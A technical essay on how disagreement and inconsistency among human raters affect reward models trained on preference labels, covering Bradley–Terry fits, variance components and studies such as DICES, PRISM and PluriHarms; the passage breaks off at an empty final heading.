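Two hypothetical groups of raters compare responses A and B, and the position of the responses doesn't affect their choices. In group 1, every rater picks A with probability 0.8 each time. In group 2, 80 percent of the raters always pick A and 20 percent always pick B.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor A | 80% | 80% |
| Fitted β × reward gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
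| Two different raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| A rater agrees with their own repeat | 68% | 100% |

The 1.39 is log(0.8/0.2). A model with one temperature uses only the share of labels, so it fits both groups identically. The probability that two raters agree, by both picking A or both picking B, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in either group. Hiring more raters doesn't help, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved for comparisons in general.

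Having each rater label the same comparison twice distinguishes the two groups. In group 1, a rater's second label is drawn independently of the first and matches it 68 percent of the time, while in group 2 it always matches. Saravanan and colleagues' measure of lasting disagreement, τ, is therefore 0 in group 1 and 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 in group 2.

Similar pairs can sometimes substitute for repeats. Suppose that the 20 percent in group 2 dislike caveats, and that a second prompt also offers a choice between an answer with a caveat and one without. In group 2, 20 percent of raters reject the caveat both times. In group 1, where 80 percent of labels on each pair favor the caveat, only 4 percent reject it both times. A developer with stable rater identifiers can therefore detect such tastes without asking anyone the same question twice. Detecting a preference that applies to only one pair, such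 as a fondness for a particular joke, still requires repeating that pair.

### How differences in taste shrink the fitted β

Group 2 is an extreme case, in which perfectly consistent raters yield a modest β. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever raters' tastes differ. Suppose that all raters share one β, and that their tastes for A over B follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the scale of the reward is known from calibration items, since choices can't determine it. What β would we estimate with a model that leaves out taste?

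The calculation uses the fact that the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) is very close to the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below cx, where c = 16√3 / (15π), or about 0.588. A rater with taste u then picks A if

Z < cβ (d + u), or equivalently Z − cβu < cβd.

Across raters, the quantity on the left is normal with variance 1 + c²β²σ². Dividing both sides by its standard deviation and converting back to a logistic curve gives

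β<sub>fitted</sub> ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346 β²σ²).

*Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) uses this approximation to convert estimates for individual clusters of people into estimates for the whole population. Applied to raters, it gives these values:

| True β | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.30 | 0.78 |
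| 5 | 5.00 | 2.81 | 1.61 | 0.84 |
| No errors at all | Infinite | 3.40 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

The fitted β measures consistency fairly well when raters' tastes hardly vary. When σ, the spread in tastes, is 2, the fitted β is almost useless for this, because raters with a true β of 2 and raters who never make a mistake get nearly the same fitted value. A manager who took a fitted β of 0.8 as evidence of carelessness might retrain raters who make no mistakes.

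*Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) describes the bridge distribution, a bell-shaped distribution that Wang and Louis introduced in 2003. In the special case where differences in taste make raters' log-odds vary around βd according to this distribution, the pooled labels follow a logistic curve exactly, with β multiplied by a number φ between 0 and 1. For example, if raters have a β of 2 and their log-odds vary with a standard deviation of about 3.1, φ is one half. Their pooled labels are then the same at every quality gap as those of raters with a β of 1 and identical tastes, so pooled labels on more pairs would not distinguish the two groups.

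If tastes vary equally on every pair, the shrinkage only compresses the reward model's scores without changing their order. Compressed scores still weaken the later training of the language model. Liu and colleagues show in their statistical survey that the ideal result of this training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling τ, and developers can compensate for the compression by lowering τ.

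Developers can't easily compensate when tastes vary more on some prompts than on others. Suppose β is 2 and the better answer is one point ahead, on average, on each of two prompts. The fitted score gap is 2 on a factual question where everybody has the same taste, but only 0.78 on a request for a poem where σ is 2. The language model will learn the factual preference more strongly, although the average quality gaps are equal. Some developers might welcome this effect, even though they didn't intend it.

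### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling can also change which response wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but the instructions the rater received and the day of the week also count.

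Their illustration is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information makes an answer one point worse for 80 percent of users and ten points better for the other 20 percent. Including it produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. If each user consistently picks the answer that is better for them, 80 percent of the labels go against mentioning the grants, as in group 2. The labels don't record how much better the chosen answer is, so the reward model learns to favor answers that omit the grants.

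With more than two responses, the result can also differ from a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The model then ranks B first, because B wins 70 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent, even though most raters prefer A.

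| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

When fitted to these percentages, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, about 0.3 points ahead of A. It predicts that 58 percent of raters will choose B over A, but 60 percent actually choose A. Without C in the data, A would have ranked first. The learned ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses the developer sampled.

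Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are also open to manipulation. The majority in the example could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50 percent, both below A's 60 percent.

How often this matters depends on how raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling recovers the ranking by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to this. The Pell Grant case violates it because a minority cares enormously about one answer but not about the other. No method can recover average utility from pooled comparisons in every such case, even with unlimited data.

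Knowing who gave each label, and asking them again, only partly solves this problem. If raters waver, a rater's repeated choices show how large the gap is relative to that rater's own errors. A student who picks the Pell Grant answer 99 times out of 100 probably has a stronger preference than one who picks it 60 times. But to add up these strengths across students, we have to assume every student has the same β. The student who picks it 60 times might care just as much but read less carefully.

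### Models that give spread its own random effects

The models from educational assessment mostly let raters differ only in their averages. Location–scale models also let the spread differ. For ratings, such a model gives each rater a severity and a residual standard deviation, and treats both as draws from a population. Ben would have a low location and a small spread, while Dev, whose average never changes, would have an ordinary location and a large spread.

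For comparisons, the same idea turns the three-term model into one where tastes and log β both vary randomly between raters:

log β<sub>r</sub> = m + w<sub>r</sub>,

where m is the average and w<sub>r</sub> is the rater's departure from it. Fitting this is harder than fitting the version for ratings. Several ratings of similar responses show their own scatter, whereas a single choice has none. A low β becomes visible only as a tendency for all of a rater's log-odds to lie closer to zero than other people's.

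Siththaranjan and colleagues take a different route and give the spread to the responses. Their mean-and-variance model assigns each response a normal distribution of utilities, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) ),

where Φ here is the normal cumulative distribution function. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The share of variation that the model attributed to the responses themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without saying which was which, so the model did detect that something was missing.

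They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 25 percent of the time. A second version of their model, which estimates probabilities for a fixed set of utility values, reduced this to 13 percent when they scored each response by the low end of its utility distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

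The method is useful because it needs no record of who labeled what, but this also means that its spread is not a measure of differences between raters. The hidden context includes a rater's own random errors, so Carla's steady dislike of caveats and Dev's changes of mind both widen the distribution. A share of 0.89 doesn't mean that the people who judged helpfulness agreed with each other or with themselves.

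### The dispute over scale and taste

Researchers who study how people choose products and travel routes have argued for years about whether a person's consistency, β, can be separated from their tastes. They call β the scale. Their models usually give each person a weight for each attribute, such as price or travel time, instead of a taste for each item.

In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) compared models on ten datasets covering choices from medical tests to pizza delivery. The standard model drew each person's weights from a normal distribution. The alternatives let scale (how consistently a person chooses) vary between people, either alone or together with the weights. In all ten datasets, a model with varying scale scored best on a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. Such models were particularly good at fitting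 people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices look random. Fiebig and colleagues also found signs that scale mattered more for medical decisions and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. They tentatively suggest that people differ more in consistency when the options are complicated.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, reply that the better fit proves nothing about scale. Only the product of scale and weight affects a choice. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a varying scale gives the products a more flexible distribution, which may fit better for that reason alone. They demonstrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in time and cost. The table shows log-likelihoods, where a value closer to zero means a better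 fit.

| Distribution of weights | Same scale for everyone | Varying scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Varying the scale greatly improves the fit with normal weights but barely improves it with lognormal weights, because a lognormal scale times a lognormal weight is another lognormal weight. All four models allow a person's weights for time and cost to be correlated. Hess and Rose also fitted a model with uncorrelated lognormal weights and a varying scale, which reached −9,326. It is the same model as the one at −9,327 in different notation, with the link between a person's sensitivity to time and to cost expressed entirely as scale instead of entirely as taste.

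Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, take the same side and say that scale measures the influence of the factors in the model relative to those outside it. A person who cares about something the researcher didn't record seems to choose at random. Likewise, if a reward model can't represent caveats, Carla's choices look erratic and she gets a low β, even though she never changes her mind.

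I don't think the sceptics' argument rules out separating Carla from Dev, since exact repeats provide evidence that a set of different choices does not. Carla repeats her answers and Dev doesn't, so the model must be missing something steady about Carla's choices. Repeats can't resolve the case where one rater's log-odds are double another's on every pair. That rater may be twice as consistent or may care twice as much, and Fiebig and colleagues themselves accept that the two descriptions are observationally equivalent. The distinction doesn't affect label prediction, but it matters a great deal when weighing one person's interests against another's, as in the Pell Grant example.

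Hess and Rose recommend adding other evidence, such as measured characteristics of the person or the choice, or a second kind of measurement. One candidate is response time, which Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use as a sign of preference strength, drawing on psychological models of decision-making. They also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can keep mispredicting a new rater however many of that rater's comparisons it is given. They describe this as a fundamental limit of binary labels, but the theorem covers only a simplified one-layer network. In their set-up, where β is 1 and the relevant features are known, fitting a Bradley–Terry model directly to enough varied comparisons would recover the new rater's reward. Response time should be more useful for estimating preference strength, though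 a rater can also be slow because the answers are long or because something interrupted them.

### Is a richer Bradley–Terry model enough?

A statistician might object that the vocabulary of educational assessment is unnecessary here. The three-term model is a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms, and Cattelan's review shows that such terms have a long history. Ulf Böckenholt published a version in 2001 with a random taste for every judge and item. Liu and colleagues' survey also connects reward learning to random-effects models for comparisons, and describes reward models that adapt to each rater's background.

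The objection is right about the algebra. It is also right that severity, the most familiar term in assessment, has no use in pairwise comparisons. For example, Raj's individual corrections to PRISM scores did not improve predictions of which answer a rater would prefer.

The richer models in current use still omit important terms. Liu and colleagues' model for choosing raters lets β vary by rater and topic but has no separate term for taste. If β can't be negative, such a model best fits the 20 percent in group 2 who always pick B by giving them a β of 0 on that pair, which treats perfectly consistent raters as if they were guessing. Sun and colleagues' model instead gives each type of rater a separate reward but all raters the same β, so an inconsistent rater appears to find all responses about equally good.

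Adding the missing terms to a model doesn't supply the data needed to estimate them. Suppose a developer records who gave each label but never repeats a pair, and raters' tastes on different pairs are unrelated. If those tastes follow the bridge distribution, each rater's full set of labels has the same probability under a β of 2 with varied tastes as under a β of 1 with identical tastes. Software for a richer model would still report estimates of both β and taste, but the split between them would come from the distribution the programmer had assumed. Generalizability theory helps developers notice this problem before they collect labels, because they have to identify which facets the design crosses and which it observes at only one level.

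The developer also has to decide whom the scores are for. Liu and colleagues say in their survey that the central statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate: an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement. A Bradley–Terry model can be written for any of these. In assessment terms, this decision means specifying the universe of admissible raters. If that universe were students who need financial aid, the Pell Grant labels would train a different chatbot.

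## Measured variance between raters and between tasks

Only a few studies have estimated these components, and most of them analysed labels collected for purposes other than training a reward model. Their estimates of the rater component range from 2 to 30 percent of the variance in a single label, and both extremes come from the same four people, under different definitions of error.

### Complete grids of ratings

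The emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat is the easiest to interpret, because all three of its raters scored all eight models' summaries of all 290 sentences. It divides the random variance of a single rating as follows:

| Component | Share |
|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% |
| Sentence × rater | 22.9% |
| Sentence | 7.3% |
| Interactions with the model that wrote the summary | 8.1% |
| Residual | 32.6% |

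In reward learning, each sentence (an "item" in the study) would be a prompt and each emoji summary a response. The eight models have no row because Sadab and Sakhawat treat them as fixed. The models account for 0.7 percent of the total sum of squares.

The rater component is large because the three raters used the five-point scale so differently, averaging 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. The sentence × rater component covers only cases where a rater was harsher on summaries of some sentences than of others, whichever model wrote them, perhaps because that rater found those sentences sadder than the other two raters did.

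Both components, which together make up 52 percent of the variance, would cancel out if raters compared two summaries of the same sentence. Based on the study's mean squares, about 4.6 points of the 8.1 percent in the fourth row are differences between summaries of the same sentence that the raters agree on, and 3.5 points are raters' leanings toward particular models. Even with the models' own small differences added, only about an eighth of the variance that affects comparisons reflects agreement about which summary is better. The rest is individual reactions and momentary errors, which the study can't separate because nobody rated a summary twice.

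Sadab and Sakhawat report a reliability of 0.336 for ranking the eight models by scores averaged over all 290 sentences and three raters. The figures are lower for single responses, which are what a reward model learns from. Two raters' scores for the same summary correlated at only 0.17 or 0.18. If differences in raters' severity also count as error, reliability is 0.12 for one rater's score and 0.28 for the average of all three.

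Even 0.336 is too high. The formula requires the variance between the models' universe scores, but we get exactly 0.336 by inserting the variance of the eight observed averages (about 0.012), which still contains rater error. The usual estimate subtracts that error. Here the mean square for models (11.85) is smaller than the mean square for model × rater (20.25), so the subtraction gives a negative variance. Setting it to zero makes the reliability zero too, which leaves no basis for Sadab and Sakhawat's calculation that 27 raters would raise it to 0.8.

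#### Safety ratings with many raters

Three raters are very few. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) used 252 raters from the United States and India. They read conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and answered up to 25 questions about its last message. If a rater answered "unsafe" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. The data cover 1,340 conversations and 101,286 conversation-rater pairs. In one part of the data, 104 raters all rated the same 350 conversations. Google researchers and others released that part in the DICES dataset.

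Homan and colleagues fitted a model in which each judgement has a hidden safety score, thresholds separate "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", and the residual variance is fixed at 1. The simplest version includes only conversation and rater effects. The results table lists their standard deviations as 2.44 and 2.33 but labels its estimates as odds ratios, which suggests that these figures are exponentials of the standard deviations. Taking logarithms and squaring gives variances of 0.79 and 0.71, so conversations would account for 32 percent of the variance, raters for 28 percent and the residual for 40 percent. This reading fits the paper's statement that the two terms explain 59 percent of the variance. Using the table's figures directly as standard deviations would give 92 percent.

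How strict a rater was therefore mattered almost as much as which conversation the rater was judging. Demographics explain only part of these differences. The standard deviation between raters was still 2.25, in the table's units, after Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age, education and several of their combinations to the model. (The two models may not cover exactly the same people, because 44 raters did not report their race.)

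Raters also differed in how strongly they reacted to harm. Experts had graded many of the conversations from benign to extreme, and Homan and colleagues let the effect of this grade vary by rater. After the same conversion, the average effect was 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some raters responded about twice as strongly as others. Strict raters were not clearly more or less sensitive than lenient ones, so a model that corrects only for strictness would miss these differences.

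The 28 percent figure may be an underestimate for the wider population. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that 123 people rated each of the 350 conversations and that the researchers excluded 19 of these raters for poor quality. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, although a person then inspected each suspicious case. Such screening removes careless raters but can also remove careful ones with unusual views, and both kinds of removal reduce the measured differences between raters.

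In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each read the same 150 prompts in random order and score from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each one helpfully. They don't report variance components, but their regressions give a lower bound on the share of variance due to prompts. Features of a prompt are the same for every rater, so they can't explain more of the variance than the prompts themselves do. In the best-fitting model, which uses a language model's internal representation of each prompt, the features explain 39 percent of the variance, so the prompts' share must be at least about that large.

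Rater traits such as education and political affiliation explain 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model includes combinations of traits. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the design, because most of the variation lies between prompts. But having every rater rate every item doesn't limit how much raters can differ, and the variance explained by traits is only a lower limit on the raters' share. Anyone with the 15,000 ratings could estimate that share directly.

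These estimates are only indirectly relevant to reward models. Li and colleagues' raters judged prompts, and a prompt's harmfulness cancels out when someone compares two responses to it. In Homan and colleagues' data, each conversation has a single final reply, so the 32 percent combines how provocative the user was with how well the chatbot handled it. Of the three grids, only the emoji study's has several responses to the same prompt.

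### How much a rater's own scale explains

Knowing how severely each rater scores is useful only if it improves predictions. Raj used a line for each of 1,394 PRISM raters to convert a reward model's scores into that rater's scores, a method he calls PEBS. Each line has an offset, which captures how generously the rater scores, and a slope, which captures how much the rater's scores change when the reward changes. The lines reduced the typical error by 8.58 percent, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale.

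Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46 percent on their own, compared with 0.74 percent for the slopes. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. So the main benefit comes from knowing that one person tends to give 80s and another 60s.

Raters' offsets have an estimated variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. It may seem odd that such large differences lead to such a small improvement, but independent errors add up as squares. If we knew every offset exactly, the typical error would fall only to

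√(25.5² − 115.7) = 23.1,

which is a reduction of about 9 percent. Severity accounts for roughly 18 percent of the squared error, and even its complete removal leaves the other 82 percent.

These corrections left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer at 68.3 percent, even though one rater ended up with a slightly negative slope.

#### Are the offsets partly due to the conversations?

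PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so a low offset could mean that the rater was severe or that the chatbots answered that person's questions badly. Raj's main test split each person's ratings at random, so some ratings from a conversation could help predict others from the same conversation, and an offset could reflect peculiarities of that conversation.

When Raj held out entire conversations instead, the improvement fell from 8.58 to 5.88 percent, and from 7.46 to 4.70 percent for offsets alone. About a third of the benefit seems to depend on seeing other ratings from the same conversation. The improvement was 7.55 percent when the method learned from a person's earlier ratings and predicted the later ones, but that split can still divide a conversation between the ratings used for learning and those being predicted.

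The remaining 5.88 percent is better evidence of lasting differences between people, but the PRISM data can't show that they differ in severity. Someone who always asks about obscure local history might get poor answers in every conversation and give low scores that any other rater would also have given.

The harm ratings from PluriHarms avoid this problem because every rater judged the same prompts. Raj's method reduced the error there by 9.66 percent, and the choice of items can't explain the reduction. However, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made the predictions worse, so we can't credit the improvement to severity alone. The two results together make it likely that PRISM's offsets reflect both real differences between raters and differences between their conversations, in unknown proportions.

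### How the definition of an error changes the result

So far, an error has meant a departure from what raters on average would say. Chew and colleagues used another definition and got nearly the opposite result. In the dataset they used, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same four people read all the labels and explanations, without knowing who had written them, and decided which ones made sense.

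Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the label with the most approvals in the second round. They then counted a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected the explanation for it, regardless of the consensus. The table gives the variance components on the log-odds scale.

| Component | Error against the consensus | Error against one's own later judgement |
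|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Annotators | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Scoring rule | 0.05 | – |

Annotators account for 2 percent of the variance under the consensus definition and 30 percent under the other definition, using the residual variance of 3.29 that a logistic model assumes.

Ambiguous items can explain the reversal. Suppose two annotators think that the second sentence follows and the other two think that it neither follows nor contradicts. Whichever label becomes the consensus, two of the four labels count as errors, so errors concentrate on ambiguous items and the item variance is large. But all four annotators may still stand by their explanations two months later, in which case the same item has no errors under the other definition. Chew and colleagues' regressions are consistent with this account. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by 9 under the consensus definition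 and by 0.68 under the other, so people were if anything more likely to stand by their labels on ambiguous items.

The large annotator component in the second column, 1.41, seems to come mostly from differences in how strictly annotators judge. When people judge their own work, a high rejection rate can mean careless labeling or strict judging. A third analysis separates these by looking at how all four annotators judged one another's labels as well as their own. The variance was 1.16 between judges but only 0.02 between the people who had written the labels, so some judges were much stricter than others, while everyone's labels were about equally acceptable. An annotator like Ben, who judges everyone's reasoning strictly, including his own, would look unreliable when judging his own work even if he labeled as carefully as the others.

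The component of 0.05 measures how much two scoring rules differ on average. Chew and colleagues call it the variance between "trials", which can be mistaken for the dataset's two rounds, but both trials score the same first-round labels. One trial checks only whether the label matches the consensus. The other reverses that result whenever the annotator later rejected the explanation, so a label that differed from the consensus then counts as correct. The component therefore does not measure whether people would have chosen different labels two months later.

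These results come from only four annotators, so they are weak evidence about people in general. The chi-squared calculation used earlier for small panels gives a range of 0.03 to 1.3 for the population variance in the first column and 0.45 to 20 in the second.

The four annotators differed from one another in lasting ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the same dataset to recognize who had written a label and its explanation. Given one example, it was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Given an average of 50 examples by the same person, none from items used in training, it was right 96 percent of the time. But the classifier could have recognized annotators by writing style alone, since one wrote longer explanations than the others and another used more words like "might". The labels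 are better evidence of a difference in judgement, because one annotator chose "neither" most often and another chose "contradicts" most often.

### Is disagreement between raters an error?

Many researchers object to calling rater variance noise. Li and colleagues describe disagreement about harm as a signal to preserve, and Chen and colleagues regard it as something for language models to learn. If two people label differently because they hold different values, neither has made a mistake, and averaging their labels may produce a view that nobody holds.

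Chew and colleagues suggest using the variance components to tell when this objection applies. If items account for most of the variance, people are probably trying to measure the same thing and finding some cases hard. If annotators and pairs of annotators account for most of it, each person may have their own truth. This approach replaces a philosophical argument with a measurement, but their own analyses show that the same labels can fit either description, depending on how the analyst defines an error. Severity like Ben's also produces a large rater component without any difference in values. Chew and colleagues caution that annotators may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

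Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict 50 of a person's harm ratings from that person's other 100. The average error was 20 points, compared with 25 when they gave it the panel's average ratings instead, so raters' differences are stable enough to predict. But a person's ratings also show whether that person uses the top of the scale, and Raj improved predictions on the same dataset with only two numbers per rater. To find differences in values, we need to know whether people rank the prompts differently. Li and colleagues found that some traits change how people respond to particular harms, but the largest effect was only 0.036 standard deviations. That analysis would miss differences in values that are unrelated to demographic or psychological traits.

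Whether a disagreement is an error depends on whose judgements the reward is supposed to predict. In generalizability theory this is the choice of a universe of raters, and it determines where each component goes in the reliability formula. In Homan and colleagues' results, one person's rating of a conversation has a reliability of 0.32 as a measure of what raters in general think. As a measure of what that person thinks, its reliability is at least 0.60, because the person's severity is then part of what is being measured. It is higher still if some of the remaining 40 percent of the variance reflects the person's stable preferences. Averaging ten people's ratings raises the reliability for raters in general to 0.82, but the average is of little use for predicting the ratings of someone whose views are unusual.

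#### When the panel is not the population

In one conversation Homan and colleagues describe, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

Suppose a panel consisted only of these two groups and their percentages held exactly. Most of the panel would call the conversation unsafe if more than 41 percent of its members were Black. A panel that mirrored the US population would have a much smaller share of Black members. A developer could therefore get either label by changing whom it recruited, even if every rater worked carefully and never changed their mind.

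If the reward is for the general public, differences between the groups are part of the population's variation, and a representative panel will average over them in the right proportions. If it is for a service whose users are mostly Black, White raters' judgements are a biased substitute, and hiring more White raters would bring the estimate closer to 36 percent, which is the wrong target. If a company instead wants to enforce a written safety policy, any rater's departure from trust-and-safety experts' reading of that policy would be an error. DICES also contains ratings from such experts.

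Developers can't use statistics to decide which population to choose, but they can use them to work out what each choice requires. Predicting a small group's judgements requires enough raters from that group. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous raters. They compared the odds of a more severe safety rating between raters without and with a college education, and estimated that this odds ratio was 3.1 times as large among Indigenous raters as among White raters. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.8 to 15.7, so the data are also compatible with no difference between the two groups in this ratio.

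Pulling each rater's line toward the average improved Raj's predictions for 72 percent of raters and worsened them for 28 percent. People with few ratings and unusual standards are especially at risk of worse predictions. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when their views matter to the decision.

Some variation is error for every population. Chew and colleagues list possible remedies for each component under both views of truth, and a person's random slips are noise under both. Factual mistakes are also errors, however many people share them.

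### Prompts within a task and differences between tasks

The sentences, conversations and prompts in these studies are all items within a single task. Their variance measures how much one emotional sentence differs from another, or one provocative conversation from another, but not how much labels for emotional sentences differ from labels for computer code.

To separate the two, the same raters would have to judge several prompts in each of several tasks. For one response to each prompt, the model would be

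X = μ + ν<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>p:t</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>rt</sub> + ν<sub>rp:t,e</sub>.

Here ν<sub>t</sub> is the general level of scores in a task, and ν<sub>p:t</sub> is how far a prompt's scores lie above or below those of the other prompts in its task. ν<sub>r</sub> is the rater's leniency across all tasks, ν<sub>rt</sub> is any extra leniency in this task, and the last term is the residual.

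In a study of one task, ν<sub>t</sub> is the same for every label and disappears into the overall average. The rater terms are more troublesome, because ν<sub>r</sub> and ν<sub>rt</sub> always occur together. What such a study reports as the rater component is really

σ²(r) + σ²(rt).

The 28 percent in the safety ratings could therefore come from people who are strict about everything or from people who are strict only about safety. If a developer measured severity on safety questions and used it to correct the same people's ratings of code, the correction would be right in the first case but would add errors in the second.

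Comparing separate studies doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Differences between sentences accounted for 7 percent of the variance in the emoji ratings, while differences between conversations accounted for 32 percent in the safety ratings. The task could explain this gap, but the studies also used different raters, scales and instructions. The choice of items also affects the result. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, taking 64 percent of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. With more clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts, the prompt component would have been larger, even if the raters and task had stayed the same.

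Chen and colleagues used two tasks, each with four annotators. In one, the annotators labelled the sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed, and in the other they judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. The annotators were easier to tell apart in the paraphrase task. However, they scored paraphrases from −5 to 5 and chose among only three labels in the other task, so the finer scale may have made their habits easier to detect.

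Sadab and Sakhawat's eight models summarized sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi, but people rated only the Bangla summaries, so the ratings can't be compared across languages. Chew and colleagues list their use of a single task as a limitation and call for similar analyses of tasks that differ in subjectivity, expertise and stakes.

PluriHarms could provide a first estimate of how much raters' severity changes between tasks, without new labels. Its prompts cover 16 categories of harmful action, from fraud to self-harm, and every rater judged all 16 categories. An analyst could treat each category as a small task. Many prompts belong to several categories, so the model would need overlapping category effects instead of nested ones. The estimate would cover only kinds of harm, which are far more alike than safety and coding are.

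## Feedback type as a facet

Unlike tasks, feedback types usually can't share a rating scale. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, and a demonstration has no score. If ratings have a variance of 4 and comparisons a variance of 0.25, that doesn't mean the ratings are noisier, because the two numbers have different units. To measure how much noise a feedback type contributes, we have to express its errors in units of reward.

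### Converting ratings and comparisons to one scale

Suppose a rating equals the response's reward plus a random error with standard deviation s. The gap between two ratings then has an error with standard deviation s√2. If one response is d points better, it gets the higher rating with probability

Φ( d / (s√2) ),

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. The logistic approximation used earlier for differences in taste turns this into a Boltzmann choice with

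β ≈ 1.2 / s.

If ratings have a typical error of one point, comparisons of the same responses are less noisy only if their β is above 1.2 per rating point.

This conversion assumes that people apply the same reward in both formats. Someone might like a caveat when she rates an answer by itself but find it tiresome next to a shorter answer. She could be perfectly consistent in each format, and no choice of β would reconcile the two. Researchers in reward learning mostly ignore this possibility. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as Boltzmann choices that follow one reward function.

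Alternatively, researchers can use a reward they already know. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded attempts at a simulated control task and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar simulator scores. These differences are noise only if the raters were trying to judge by that score.

### Calibration on known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, get around this by telling people what the reward is. Their test world is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, each worth a certain number of points. In a demonstration, the person steers a marker across the grid. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two paths. In an emergency stop, the person picks the point where a path should end.

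With r as the known reward, the fitted β maximizes the sum, over all labels c, of

β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′)).

For comparisons, the estimated β is the value at which the person's expected reward under the model equals the reward they actually earned. Someone who is right ten times out of ten has no finite estimate, because a larger β always fits better. It is therefore impossible to tell from a few labels how consistent a very careful person is.

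Ghosal and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose β they knew. Each simulated person gave five labels for each of four calibration rewards, then five more for a new reward that the system had to infer. The average error in the fitted β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three feedback types. The researchers also measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behavior lost by following the inferred reward. For very noisy people, the fitted β led to much less regret than the usual β of 1, and about as little as the true β.

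Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the researchers simulated some of them. Fitting β helped with demonstrations from simulated people who undervalued later rewards or focused too much on the most intense moments. For those with both biases, regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with a full model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them, because the best-fitting β changed from one reward to the next.

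A bias can also affect one feedback type but not another. A person who misjudges the results of moves plans bad routes, but can still recognize the better of two finished routes. This is a good reason to fit β separately for each feedback type.

### Overestimating and underestimating β

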